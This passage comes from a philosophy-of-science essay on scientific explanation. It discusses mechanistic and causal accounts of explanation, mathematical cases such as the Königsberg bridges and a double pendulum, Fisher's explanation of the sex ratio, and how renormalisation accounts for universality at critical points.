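Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that they had never held this principle. They said that more *relevant* detail improves an explanation. On their view, a complete explanation would describe the whole mechanism, which contains everything relevant to the behaviour and nothing else, but an explanation can be good without being complete in this sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver has also said that scientists often leave out details for legitimate pragmatic reasons.

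This reply answers the charge that mechanists want detail for its own sake, but it depends heavily on what counts as "relevant". A millimetre of giant axon has hundreds of millions of sodium channels. Each one seems to pass Craver's test, since opening it changes the voltage very slightly and firing the axon opens it. If each is relevant, a complete explanation of one impulse has to include which channels opened and when, and Woodward's objection about the gas applies again. Craver and Kaplan could avoid this by adopting Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance, since it hardly matters which channels are open once the total sodium conductance is fixed. But then an explanation by total conductance omits almost nothing relevant, and Levy is right about the impulse.

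Craver is still right that the Hodgkin-Huxley model doesn't explain why the conductances depend on voltage as they do. The structure of the channel proteins matters a great deal for explaining that. So whether the model is a sketch or a good explanation depends on what one wants to explain.

Hochstein adds in *Mechanistic Mayhem* that even if more relevant detail always improves an explanation, it may not improve any particular model. Scientists often need several models of the same mechanism, each simplifying it differently. Combining them into one model may be impossible because their simplifications contradict each other.

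### Quarter-neurons

Franklin-Hall (2016) objects that new mechanists can't say which descriptions in terms of parts are good ones. Her example is a neuron that releases signalling chemicals at one end when it receives them at the other. The textbook explanation describes channels, ions and a wave of changing voltage. She constructs three bad explanations that are also true descriptions of organised parts.

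One account mentions a faint vibration of the membrane, which always follows the arrival of the chemicals but has no effect on what happens next. Another divides the neuron into four big chunks, each changing the state of the next until the last releases the chemicals. A third tracks every atom.

Mechanists can exclude the vibration if they adopt Woodward's account of causation, since stopping it would change nothing. Machamer and some others say instead that causes are activities and that there is no general account of what makes something an activity. As Franklin-Hall observes, they can then say only that competent scientists don't count the vibration as an activity.

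The chunks are harder to exclude. Craver requires real components to be detectable in several ways, have stable properties and be usable for changing other things. A quarter of a neuron meets all these requirements. It also passes his test, because interfering with any chunk can stop the release, and stimulating the neuron changes every chunk. Defining components as what lies causally between input and output doesn't exclude the chunks either, because they lie there too.

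A mechanist can reply that the explanation by chunks is genuine but shallow. Someone who knows about sodium channels can work out that halving the sodium outside the axon would lower sodium's balancing voltage by about 17 millivolts, and so make the impulse smaller, but someone who knows only about the chunks can't. This seems a good reason to prefer channels, but it relies again on Woodward's standard of depth, and by that standard an explanation by atoms might be better still. Many mechanists want to stop at the parts just below the behaviour they are explaining, but they need to distinguish real components from arbitrary pieces before they can say which parts those are.

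### Explaining an event and explaining a regularity

Woodward and the philosopher Michael Rescorla have accused mechanists of denying that laws like the ideal gas law explain anything. Siegel and Craver reply that this confuses etiological with constitutive explanation. Suppose Anna's balloon pops after she heats it with a hair dryer. The gas law helps explain why it popped, because it relates the heating to the expansion. But explaining why gases expand when heated requires saying something about the molecules, because the gas law only restates that fact more precisely.

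Rescorla's own example is a type of psychological model that treats perception as statistical inference. These models relate what people see to the light reaching their eyes and to their earlier experience, without mentioning neurons. Siegel and Craver accept that such a model can explain why John sees a green circle, but they think it doesn't explain why his visual system works approximately as the model describes.

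They therefore reject the claim that every explanation must describe a mechanism. Instead, they hold that an explanation must describe either a cause of what happened or a relevant feature of the mechanism underlying it. An etiological explanation can thus cite a cause without describing a mechanism. This settles the earlier argument about the drug trial, since "because of the drug" can explain why the patients recovered.

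The requirement still holds for constitutive explanations, but it is now hard to deny because Siegel and Craver define them as explanations that give information about a system's inner causal structure. This definition leaves open whether a system's behaviour can be explained in other ways, and they allow that its evolution or development may explain it. Chirimuuta's efficient-coding explanations seem to appeal to neither a system's history nor its inner workings. Siegel and Craver also report that Levy, who is sympathetic to mechanism, thinks some understanding might come from explanations that are neither causal nor constitutive. If such explanations exist, they count against the causal requirement too.

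### Pathways, cascades and the limits of the word

Lauren Ross argues that biologists use several causal concepts and that philosophers have been wrong to treat them all as mechanisms. According to Ross, biologists who speak of a mechanism usually have something like a machine in mind. They "drill down" into a system to find its parts and describe in detail how these interact. They think of a pathway as more like a road. A metabolic pathway shows which substance turns into which, and a gene expression pathway leads from a gene through intermediate products to a trait. In each case biologists follow something as it moves through a system and deliberately leave out how each step works. As Hochstein quotes Ross, mechanisms specify "how" X causes Y, while pathways capture only "that" it does.

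Ross makes a similar case for cascades, such as the one that makes blood clot. A small trigger activates a few molecules, each activates many of the next kind, and the process becomes hard to stop. If every molecule activated a hundred others, three steps would turn one active molecule into a million. This amplification explains why a tiny trigger can have a large effect, and you can understand it without knowing how any of the molecules works.

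Pathways and cascades are good evidence that an explanation can be causal without describing a mechanism in the biologists' sense. Some mechanists reply that both are abstract descriptions of mechanisms, because they give information about real causal structure. Hochstein thinks Ross is asking how scientists classify their explanations, while the mechanists are asking what the systems are like. A cell could contain a mechanism in the mechanists' sense even if a biologist explains its behaviour by a pathway.

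That answer is available only because mechanists now use the word "mechanism" very broadly. On Glennan's "minimal" definition, which many have adopted, a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for some phenomenon. It needn't be a machine, have a purpose, work regularly or have parts in definite places. Michael Silberstein argued in 2021 that this breadth leaves mechanists with a dilemma. If they insist on taking systems apart into parts with definite locations, their theory doesn't fit the brain, where the behaviour of whole networks constrains what the parts do. If they don't, the theory may become trivial. Hochstein replies that taking a system apart is a method for studying it, and that a mechanism can exist even where the method works badly.

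In the 2024 revision of the encyclopedia entry on mechanisms, Craver, James Tabery and Phyllis Illari use organisation to distinguish a mechanism from an aggregate, whose properties are sums over its parts. The pressure of an ideal gas is a sum of many small impacts, and swapping the molecules around doesn't change it. Yet the same entry uses the molecules in a heated balloon as an example of constitutive explanation by an underlying mechanism. Either the gas is only an aggregate, and constitutive explanation doesn't always need a mechanism, or the gas is a mechanism, and the requirement that mechanisms be organised can't rule out much.

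Craver, Tabery and Illari answer the charge that the term "mechanism" is trivial by listing things that are not mechanisms, including correlations, symmetries, fundamental laws and mathematical necessities. So even if we apply the term to more and more causal systems, an explanation that depends on a mathematical fact could still be a counterexample to the requirement that explanations describe mechanisms.

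## The case for non-causal explanation from mathematics

The best-known explanation of this sort comes from Königsberg, now Kaliningrad, where in the eighteenth century seven bridges joined an island, two river banks and a fourth area of land to the east. Nobody had managed to take a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once, and in 1735 the mathematician Leonhard Euler showed why.

Two bridges ran from the island to the north bank, two to the south bank and one to the eastern area, which also had a bridge to each bank. The island therefore had five bridges and the other areas had three each. A walker who passes through an area arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, so each visit uses two. A walk that crosses every bridge exactly once must therefore start or end in any area with an odd number of bridges. Since a walk has only one start and one end, such a walk is possible only if at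 most two areas have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did.

Removing any one bridge would have made the walk possible, because two areas would then have had an odd number of bridges and two an even number. If one of the bridges between the island and the north bank had collapsed, for example, a walker could have crossed the six remaining bridges once each. The walker could start on the south bank, cross to the island, return by the other bridge, and go on to the eastern area, the island, the north bank and the eastern area again.

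In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, Lange (2013) argues that explanations like Euler's are not causal. He contrasts the real reason for the walkers' failure, the layout of the bridges, with other possible reasons, such as a gunman ready to shoot anyone who stepped onto a certain bridge. Good armour could have got a walker past the gunman, but no equipment would have helped with the layout. If Lange is right, the causal requirement and the mechanism requirement are both false.

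### Strawberries and pendulums

Lange's simplest example is a mother who tries to share 23 strawberries evenly among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by 3. If each child gets seven, two are left over, and no other way of handing them out gives equal shares.

A double pendulum is closer to ordinary science. It consists of one pendulum hanging from the weight of another, and both swing in the same vertical plane. Let α and β be the angles that the upper and lower rods make with the vertical. An equilibrium is a position in which the pendulum will stay if someone places it there at rest. One can find the equilibria from the potential energy,

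*U* = −(*m* + *M*)*gL* cos α − *MgK* cos β,

where *m* and *M* are the upper and lower masses, *L* and *K* are the lengths of their rods, and *g* is the strength of gravity. The forces balance where a tiny change in either angle leaves *U* the same, which means that sin α and sin β are both zero. Each rod must therefore point straight down or straight up, and this gives four equilibria. Lange regards this as a causal explanation, because it depends on the particular forces at work.

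He also gives an explanation that leaves those forces out. Each position of the pendulum is a pair of angles, and each angle returns to its starting value after a full turn. The possible positions therefore form a surface shaped like a ring doughnut, or torus. Now imagine *U* as the height of a landscape on this surface. Wherever the landscape is level there is an equilibrium, which may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, like a mountain pass. On a torus these obey the equation

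minima − saddles + maxima = 0,

provided that every level point is a simple case of one of the three. The landscape must have a lowest point and a highest point, so it must also have at least two saddles, which makes at least four equilibria. The same reasoning applies to a double pendulum with lopsided weights or with springs attached, although its equilibria will be in different places.

Suppose we want to know why a plain double pendulum and one with springs both have at least four equilibria. Lange objects that working out the forces for each separately would make the match look like a coincidence. The argument from the torus shows that it isn't one.

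This is a good reason to value the argument from the torus, but it doesn't show that the argument is non-causal. Causal explanations can also cover many systems at once, as the textbook account of gas pressure does. Lange agrees that leaving out causal detail doesn't make an explanation non-causal. He relies instead on how necessary the explaining facts are.

### Lange's argument from necessity

Many causal explanations use mathematics. Physicists evaluate an integral to calculate the electric field around Woodward's charged wire, but Lange counts the explanation as an ordinary causal one because it describes how the charges produce the field.

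Some cicadas emerge only every 13 or 17 years, and both numbers are prime. If a predator has a four-year cycle, cicadas with a 12-year cycle would meet it every time they emerged, while those with a 13-year cycle would meet it only every 52 years. Some biologists have suggested that natural selection favoured prime cycles for this reason. The philosopher Alan Baker presented this as a mathematical explanation of a physical fact. Lange replies that an explanation by natural selection is causal, even if it includes some arithmetic. He argues that only a narrower fact, that prime cycles tend to reduce meetings with such predators, has a distinctively mathematical explanation.

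For the bridges, Lange's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who asks why people failed to make the walk takes the layout of the bridges for granted.
2. Given that layout, the walk is mathematically impossible. This is a stronger impossibility than any causal law can impose, because it would remain if the causal laws were different.
3. A causal explanation works by describing the causes of an outcome, so it can't show the outcome to be more inevitable than the causal laws make it.
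4. No causal explanation can therefore account for how inevitable the walkers' failure was.
5. Euler's result does account for it, because it limits what any causes could bring about.
6. Euler's explanation therefore works in a way that no causal explanation can.

One could object to the opening premise by pointing out that the bridges stayed in place for causal reasons, just as there are causal reasons why strawberries don't multiply while someone hands them out. Lange answers that these causes are not part of the explanation. If a bridge had collapsed during an attempt, we would say that the walker had not crossed the arrangement of bridges we were asking about.

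The pendulum raises a different difficulty, because the argument from the torus uses a law of nature. It assumes that a system is in equilibrium when the net force on each part is zero, which is a case of Newton's second law. Lange replies that this law is more necessary than the laws of particular forces, because it belongs to the framework within which any force must act. If gravity had weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, bodies would still have accelerated in proportion to the force on them.

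Lange says that conservation laws also explain by constraint. The total momentum of Salmon's baby and carriage would have stayed at zero whatever forces they exerted on each other. Lange also treats the geometry of spacetime as part of the framework, which supports Woodward's early claim that the slow clock on the spaceship has a geometrical explanation. If these cases are sound, non-causal explanation is common in physics and not confined to mathematical puzzles such as the bridge problem.

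The argument depends on treating the inevitability of the failure as part of what needs explaining. If we only want to know why one person failed last Tuesday, we can say that after six crossings she was standing where she had no uncrossed bridge left. That seems a good causal answer, and Lange can accept it, since he allows that the same fact may have both a causal and a non-causal explanation. But Euler's result, unlike this answer, explains why everyone who tried ended up in a similar position.

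### When an explanation mentions causes

By Woodward's 2003 test, the number of strawberries is a cause of the mother's failure, since she would have succeeded with 24. She would also have succeeded with 22 strawberries and two children. Lange accepts that these numbers are causes, but denies that this makes the explanation causal. On his definition, an explanation is causal only if it works *by* describing the network of causes.

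In the strawberry case, Lange argues that the numbers help to explain the failure by making success mathematically impossible. The numbers are also causes, but this doesn't matter to the explanation. If we replace the strawberries with 23 spots of light on a wall, which are pseudo-processes in Salmon's sense, the spots have no causal influence on anything. They still can't form three equal groups, and the arithmetic explains this just as well.

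Lange's definition also allows an explanation to be causal even if it cites no cause. For example, we can explain why a body keeps moving at a steady speed by pointing out that no forces act on it. Many philosophers deny that an absence can be a cause, but Lange still counts this explanation as causal because it gives information about the causal network.

A defender of the causal requirement will say that Euler's result also tells us about the causal network, since it implies that no causal process can complete the walk. Strevens thinks the result explains in this way. Lange replies that every fact carries some information of this kind. If the cat is on the mat, for example, then its being elsewhere has caused nothing. The test is whether the explanation depends on that information, and the example of the spots of light suggests that the arithmetical explanation doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia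 of Philosophy adds that proposed non-causal explanations often concern why something is possible or impossible, whereas causal ones typically concern why one possible outcome occurred and not another.

### Arguments that run backwards

Carl Craver and Mark Povich argued in 2017 that Lange's account has the same problem with direction that the flagpole example raised for Hempel's. Povich describes two of their examples in *The Narrow Ontic Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation*.

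Suppose Marta has walked over each of a city's bridges exactly once. Nobody can do this where four areas each have an odd number of bridges, as in Königsberg in 1735, so Marta's city must have a different layout. This conclusion follows with mathematical necessity, just as the failure of Königsberg's walkers to cross each bridge exactly once did, but Marta's walk doesn't explain why her city's bridges are where they are.

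The other example involves a trefoil knot, which no one can untie without cutting the string if its ends are joined. This explains why Terry failed to untie one. But if Terry did untie his shoelace, we can deduce that it didn't contain a trefoil knot, though this doesn't explain why it didn't. In each reversed case, the argument gives us an excellent reason to believe its conclusion but doesn't explain why the conclusion is true.

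Lange's 2013 account offers a possible reply. It requires the explaining facts either to be more necessary than causal laws or to be part of the arrangement or task that the questioner takes for granted. Lange used this condition to reject the explanation that planets have elliptical orbits because each planet's distances from two fixed points add up to a constant, and any curve with this property is an ellipse. The fact about distances isn't more necessary than causal laws, and it isn't part of what we mean by a planetary orbit. Similarly, Marta's walk isn't normally part of what we mean by the layout of a city's bridges.

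This reply doesn't seem to be enough. Someone could ask why the bridges that Marta crossed in this way don't have Königsberg's layout. The walk is now part of the question, but it explains the layout no better than before. Lange would need a further reason to rule out such questions.

The condition may also count too many explanations as distinctively mathematical. If we take for granted the height of a flagpole, the angle of the sun and the straight path of light, the length of the shadow follows by trigonometry. Yet most philosophers treat this as an ordinary causal explanation that happens to use mathematics. Povich reports that Lange, in a later reply, seems to accept that the flagpole case is distinctively mathematical. Accepting it makes the category much less distinctive than it seemed from the example of the bridges.

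In Povich's own solution, both causal and mathematical explanations work by showing that what we want to explain would have been different if something else had been different. Facts about the world settle which of these claims are true and which way the dependence runs. To separate the bridges from the flagpole, Povich narrows the explanation by moving the empirical premise into the explanandum. We then ask why Marta failed to cross bridges *with this layout*, and her failure can depend only on the mathematics.

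This account can exclude the reversed arguments if Marta's failure depends on the mathematics but the city's layout does not. This is plausible, since builders decided where to put the bridges. But Povich admits that the account is incomplete until someone explains how a natural fact can depend on a mathematical one. Salmon's account can't explain this dependence, because no causal process connects a theorem to a walker.

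### One theory for both kinds

Povich is one of several philosophers who want a single theory of causal and non-causal explanation. Most of them begin with Woodward's idea that an explanation answers what-if questions. In *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, Woodward (2018) explored how to loosen his own theory to include non-causal cases.

One way for Woodward to accommodate non-causal explanation is to keep what-if questions but drop the requirement that the answers describe the results of interventions. His example is the stability of planetary orbits, which seems to depend on the number of dimensions of space. A planet moves faster when it is closer to the sun, and the pull needed to keep it in a circle grows with the inverse cube of the distance. If something pushes the planet 10 per cent closer, the pull it needs rises by about 37 per cent. In three dimensions, gravity follows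 an inverse-square law and rises by only 23 per cent, so the planet swings back out. In four dimensions, gravity would naturally follow an inverse-cube law and also rise by 37 per cent, so nothing would bring the planet back. In five, gravity would rise by 52 per cent and draw the planet further in.

We can therefore say what would happen to the orbits if space had more dimensions, but nobody can intervene to add one. Woodward had already suggested in 2003 that this makes the explanation non-causal, if it is an explanation at all.

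The other way is to allow the link between explanans and explanandum to hold for mathematical or conceptual reasons. For example, a city can demolish one of the Königsberg bridges and so change whether the walk is possible, but the link between the layout and the possibility of the walk is a theorem. On this view, the explanation lets us answer what-if questions about real interventions and is still non-causal.

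Alexander Reutlinger has proposed a general theory without interventions. As Emmerson (2021), in *A Defence of Manipulationist Noncausal Explanation*, sets it out, an explanation must meet three conditions:

- its generalisations, its statements of particular conditions and its explanandum are all at least approximately true
- the generalisations and conditions together entail the explanandum, or a probability for it
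- the generalisations imply that the explanandum, or its probability, would have been different if the conditions had differed in at least one possible way.

Reutlinger's conditions cover falling stones, bridges and much else, but they bring back the problem of direction. Taken alone, they allow the flagpole's height to be explained by its shadow, which Woodward's interventions ruled out. Emmerson quotes a similar complaint that Lange made in 2019 against several theories of this type.

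Woodward wanted to include both cases, but interventions show which way the explanation runs only for the bridges, not for orbits and dimensions. Knocking down a bridge changes whether Marta can make the walk, while persuading her to stay at home leaves the layout as it was. If stable orbits required space to have three dimensions or fewer, however, one could also argue from stable orbits to the number of dimensions, and a theory based only on what-if questions would need some other reason for preferring one direction.

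### Had 23 been divisible by 3

Some philosophers go further and ask what would have happened if the mathematics itself had been different. If 23 had been divisible by 3, it seems, the mother would have succeeded. But 23 couldn't possibly have been divisible by 3. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, we consider the possible situations most like the actual one in which the supposition holds and check what else is true in them. Here there are no such situations, so any conclusion counts as true, including that the mother would still have failed. We therefore can't learn from either counterfactual what her failure depends on.

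Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, try to make sense of such suppositions using structural equations, which researchers normally use to represent how variables affect one another. They use these equations to model an impossible change in the mathematics and the difference it would make to a physical fact.

Any such method has to stop the change from spreading to the rest of arithmetic. If 23 were divisible by 3 and 24 still were, their difference, 1, would be too, so the mother could share a single uncut strawberry evenly among three children. One can avoid this by altering other parts of arithmetic or by refusing to draw the inference. But the answer to the what-if question then depends on what one chooses to hold fixed, and there is much less to guide that choice in arithmetic than in a physical experiment. Salmon distrusted counterfactuals for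 a similar reason, even when what they supposed was possible.

Woodward's treatment of the bridges doesn't need impossible suppositions. We can explain how long a stone takes to fall by asking what would happen if the drop were higher or the earth heavier, without supposing that the law of gravitation is false. Likewise, we can change the number of strawberries and hold arithmetic fixed. We need an impossible supposition only if, like Povich, we include the number of strawberries in the explanandum, so that only the mathematics is left to vary.

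Considering only possible changes has a drawback. Imagine a law of nature that stopped people from sharing 23 strawberries among three children but allowed them to share 24. We would give the same answers to questions about 23 and 24 strawberries as we do now. Yet the mother's failure would be less inevitable than it really is, and Lange thinks the mathematics explains this extra inevitability. A theory based on what-if questions can include the fact that the link is mathematical, but it doesn't use the strength of the link to explain anything.

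### Socrates' death and Xanthippe's widowhood

In his 2003 book, Woodward treated interventions as a mark of causation. Emmerson argues that this is a mistake, using an example the philosopher Jaegwon Kim published in the 1970s.

When Socrates died from drinking hemlock, his wife Xanthippe became a widow. If his friend Crito had knocked the cup out of his hand, Socrates would have lived and Xanthippe would not have been widowed then. We can therefore change whether she is a widow by intervening on whether he dies. But his death doesn't seem to *cause* her widowhood. No physical influence has to reach her, and she becomes a widow at the same instant, however far away she is, because of what the word "widow" means.

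The dependence also has a direction. Emmerson says that any intervention on Xanthippe's widowhood would have to go through Socrates' death. That isn't quite right, because a divorce the day before would also have prevented her from becoming a widow. But the divorce would not have saved Socrates, which confirms that his death doesn't depend on her widowhood.

Emmerson extends the point to constitutive explanation. One can stop the mimosa leaf from folding by blocking its release of potassium, but one can't use the folding to change the cells without acting on the cells themselves. Kareem Khalifa and colleagues object that a change to the parts is already a change to the whole. An intervention would then affect both directly, as a fall in air pressure affects both the barometer and the storm, so it couldn't show that one explains the other.

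Emmerson replies by comparing two cases. In the first, Xanthippe's widowhood and the existence of the set whose only member is Socrates both depend on whether Socrates exists, but we can't change either by changing the other. In the second, we can change a diamond's hardness by rearranging its carbon atoms, with no third factor behind both. This shows that the hardness depends on the atoms. It is less clear that this case meets Woodward's original definition, which requires the intervention to affect the hardness only through the arrangement, as if the two were separate.

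The widow example raises that problem less, and Woodward now accepts it as non-causal. By his 2003 test, the layout of the bridges is a cause of the walkers' failure, so a defender of the causal requirement could call Euler's explanation causal. But the same test makes Socrates' death a cause of Xanthippe's widowhood. To avoid that result, the defender could add that a causal link must not hold purely as a matter of meaning or mathematics. The link between the bridges and the walkers' failure would then not be causal either.

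## The case for non-causal explanation from equilibrium and universality

Some candidates for non-causal explanation don't rely on mathematical necessity. They account for an outcome by showing that it would have come about from many different starting points, or in systems made of quite different things. *Equilibrium explanation* (Sober, 1983) uses the ratio of males to females as its main example.

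### Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio

Most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females. This is puzzling, because one male can father many young. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, one male elephant seal may control a harem of up to a hundred females. A herd with fewer males could therefore breed faster.

The biologist Ronald Fisher gave the standard explanation of even sex ratios in 1930. Suppose a population of 40 males and 60 females produces 120 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so males average three offspring and females two. Parents of sons can therefore expect more grandchildren. If a tendency to have sons is inherited, it will spread and males will become more common. With 60 males and 40 females, parents of daughters have the advantage. The advantage disappears only when the numbers are even. The argument also holds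 for species with harems, where a few males father most of the young, because the average per male is the same.

Fisher didn't say what the sex ratio was a thousand years ago or how it has changed since, so Sober thought that Fisher's explanation isn't causal. A causal explanation would show how the present ratio actually came about, whereas Fisher's shows that it would have come about "regardless of which of a variety of causal scenarios actually transpired" (Sober, quoted in Skow 2017, *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*). One could list all the possible histories and say that one of them took place, but Sober thought that such a list may not identify the cause.

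Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* describes how Sober made this a matter of degree. A marble released anywhere in a round bowl ends up at the bottom, which is a global equilibrium. In a tray with two hollows, each hollow is only a local equilibrium, so to explain why the marble is in the left one, we have to say something about where it started. Fisher's equilibrium is almost global, since only a population that is entirely male or entirely female can't reach it. In such cases, Sober wrote, we are "in one natural sense, ignorant of the event's cause", but we can still explain the event.

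Sober's argument works against the strict mechanism requirement, because Fisher traced no process. To refute the causal requirement as well, Sober has to assume that the only relevant causes are earlier states of the population. But under Woodward's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, anything that changes the equilibrium is a cause of it, including how much parents have to invest in each sex.

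Suppose a son takes twice as much food to raise as a daughter. When males and females are equally common, sons and daughters have the same number of offspring on average, but parents can raise two daughters on the food one son needs, so a tendency to have daughters spreads. The population settles at one son to two daughters. Each son then has on average twice as many offspring as each daughter, which exactly makes up for the extra food.

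The equilibrium also depends on mating habits. In some parasitic wasps, brothers compete to mate with their own sisters, so extra sons are largely wasted. In the simplest version of W. D. Hamilton's 1967 model, if the young of two mothers mate only among themselves, the population settles at one son to three daughters.

*Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives a more familiar example, a cup of coffee that is at the temperature of the office because it has been standing there for hours. We don't need to know how hot the coffee was when it was poured to explain its temperature now. But the temperature of the office is surely a cause of the coffee's temperature, since heating the office would have left the coffee warmer.

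Woodward's answer seems right about all these cases, but it leaves something out. When we explain the temperature of the coffee, we also point out that its original temperature made no difference. A theory on which we explain an outcome by identifying what would change it has no obvious place for information about what would not change it. This second kind of information seems to matter much more in the physics of phase transitions.

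### Fluids and magnets near the critical point

At sea level, water boils at 100 °C and turns into steam about 1,600 times less dense. Under higher pressure it boils at a higher temperature, and the two densities are closer together. At 374 °C and about 218 atmospheres the difference disappears. This is water's critical point. Just below the critical temperature *T*c, the difference in density follows the rule

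density of liquid − density of vapour ∝ (*T*c − *T*)^β

where β is called a critical exponent. Experiments give a β of about 0.33 for water, and also for carbon dioxide, xenon and many other fluids. Getting eight times closer to the critical temperature roughly halves the difference in density.

Magnets have critical points too. Each atom in a magnet acts like a tiny magnet, called a spin, and in some crystals the spins can point only up or down along one axis. When the crystal is cold, the spins form an orderly pattern. Heating it weakens the order, which vanishes at the critical temperature. In these crystals, the order shrinks with the same exponent as the density difference in fluids, about 0.33. Physicists call this agreement between very different systems universality.

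The van der Waals equation explains the behaviour of gases more deeply than the ideal gas law by Woodward's standard, but it wrongly predicts an exponent of 0.5. It treats each molecule as responding to the average of all the others, an approximation that fails near the critical point. In *Universality Caused*, Sullivan explains this failure using the correlation length, the distance over which fluctuations in one part of a system go together with fluctuations in another. This distance is short far from the critical point but becomes infinite at the critical point, so physicists can't treat the system as a collection of small, nearly independent regions.

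### Renormalisation step by step

Physicists deal with this problem by a method called renormalisation. They usually begin with the Ising model, a grid of spins that each have the value +1 or −1. The energy of an arrangement is

−*J* Σσᵢσⱼ − μ*H* Σσᵢ

where the first sum covers pairs of neighbouring spins, *J* measures how strongly neighbours favour agreement, and the second term gives the effect of an outside magnetic field *H*, with μ the strength of each spin. The lower its energy, the more probable an arrangement is. The same model can represent a fluid if +1 stands for a small region of space with a molecule in it and −1 for an empty one.

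Leo Kadanoff proposed grouping the spins into blocks in 1966, and Kenneth Wilson turned the idea into a general method a few years later. For a three-dimensional grid it goes roughly like this:

1. Divide the grid into blocks of two by two by two, and replace the eight spins in each block by their average.
2. Shrink the picture to half its size, so that the blocks are as far apart as the original spins were. Averages are smaller than the original values because some spins cancel, so multiply them by about 1.43. This makes fluctuations at the critical temperature as large as before.
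3. Work out an energy formula for the blocks that gives the same large-scale behaviour. The interactions in it will generally have new strengths.
4. Do the same to the blocks, and keep going.

Most details in the energy formula fade with each round, such as weak interactions between spins that are not neighbours, or the kind of grid the atoms form. Physicists call such details irrelevant. Even the slowest to fade keeps only about 56 per cent of its strength each round, which leaves about 0.3 per cent after ten rounds.

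Two quantities grow with each round: the effect of an outside field and the distance from the critical temperature, which roughly triples. If the system starts exactly at the critical temperature with no field, both stay at zero, and the energy formula settles into a form that further rounds leave unchanged. Physicists call this form a fixed point. Fluids and magnets with one axis reach the same fixed point, so they belong to the same universality class.

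After one round, the system looks like one that is three times as far from the critical temperature and 1.43 times as ordered. So tripling the distance multiplies the order by 1.43, and since 3 to the power 0.326 is 1.43, the exponent must be about 0.33.

### Explaining by what doesn't matter

Robert Batterman has argued since 2000 that renormalisation explains universality without citing causes. It shows why the details that distinguish one system from another do not affect the exponent, and Batterman holds that this is the explanation. According to Rodriguez (2021), Batterman's main insight is that certain deliberate distortions allow physicists to give a single explanation for such a large class of phenomena.

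One distortion is to treat the system as infinitely large, since a correlation length can't be infinite in a finite sample. A critic can reply that this simplification is convenient but hardly matters. A crystal one centimetre across has about 30 million atoms along each edge. With a correlation-length exponent of about 0.63, the correlation length would reach the size of the crystal only when the temperature is within about one part in a trillion of the critical temperature. Everywhere else in the critical region, the finite crystal behaves almost exactly like an infinite one.

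Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, developed the claim into an account of minimal models, which leave out almost everything about the systems they explain. They hold that a minimal model explains because of a further story about why a whole class of systems, including the model, behaves alike on a large scale. This story shows that the details on which the systems differ are irrelevant. Most philosophers would say instead that a minimal model explains because it shares the important features of the real system.

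The Ising model is a good case for Batterman and Rice. It represents a fluid as full and empty boxes on a grid, which is false of any real fluid. *Moving Beyond Causes* quotes Strevens as saying that no causal account of explanation "allows non-veridical models to explain". If the Ising model does explain how fluids behave, a defender of causal explanation has to say which parts of it are accurate and why the false parts don't undermine the explanation. Batterman and Rice also apply their account to Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio, which covers species that differ greatly in how they mate and how they inherit their sex. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* argues that scientists often look for a model in the right universality class instead of looking for causes or mechanisms that the real systems share.

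The best argument from universality is that citing common features doesn't fully explain why different systems behave alike. If someone lists everything that water and a magnetic crystal have in common near their critical points, we can still ask why their enormous differences don't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Batterman with stressing that we are right to find such an explanation unsatisfying, and notes that many theories of explanation can't account for what it lacks.

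Lange raised three objections to this account in 2015. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* replies that all three mistake what Batterman and Rice were trying to explain. It argues that Lange took them to be describing how a model explains one particular system, when they wanted to explain why physically diverse systems show the same pattern. One could regard renormalisation as merely a way to check that an explanation of xenon's exponent of 0.33 can safely leave out the shape of its atoms. But when we ask why xenon and a magnet have the same exponent, the fact that their differences have no effect is part of the answer.

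### What the exponent does depend on

But a list of irrelevant details can't be the whole answer. A crystal's colour, owner and price are all irrelevant to its exponent, and no list of such details, however long, explains why the exponent is 0.33 instead of 0.5. Reutlinger, in *Does the Counterfactual Theory of Explanation Apply to Non-Causal Explanations in Metaphysics?*, counts renormalisation among the non-causal explanations, but holds that any explanation, causal or not, must show how the explanandum depends on something.

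Renormalisation shows that the exponent depends on the number of dimensions, the directions in which the spins can point, and how quickly the interactions weaken with distance. The exponent is about 0.37 for a three-dimensional magnet whose spins can point in any direction, and exactly 1/8 for a flat grid of up-or-down spins.

In his 2018 paper on non-causal explanation, Woodward explored a third way to loosen his theory, besides the two that accommodate the dimensions of space and the bridges of Königsberg. He considered dropping the requirement that explanations answer what-if questions, so that information about what makes no difference can contribute to an explanation. His theory could then count Batterman's account as explanatory, but it would need some way to exclude the list of colours, owners and prices. It seems safer to say that information about irrelevance adds to an explanation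 that already identifies what the outcome depends on.

Conditional irrelevance, which Woodward used in reply to Franklin-Hall, is a milder option that needs no change to the theory. *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance* (Woodward 2018) presents it as a general strategy for handling causal complexity, and it fits universality well. Once we fix the dimensions, the possible directions of the spins and the range of their interactions, changing the atoms doesn't change the exponent. But if the coarse variables are causes, the explanation is an ordinary causal one that leaves out a lot of detail, as the textbook explanation of gas pressure does.

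Whether they are causes is harder to settle. Physicists have measured an exponent of a little under 0.4 in a block of iron, and of about 0.13 in a film of iron one atom thick on a tungsten surface. The tungsten also holds the spins to one axis, so the two samples differ in more than thickness. But the thickness and the axis are both physical features that an experimenter can alter, and altering them changes the exponent, so they look like causes by Woodward's test.

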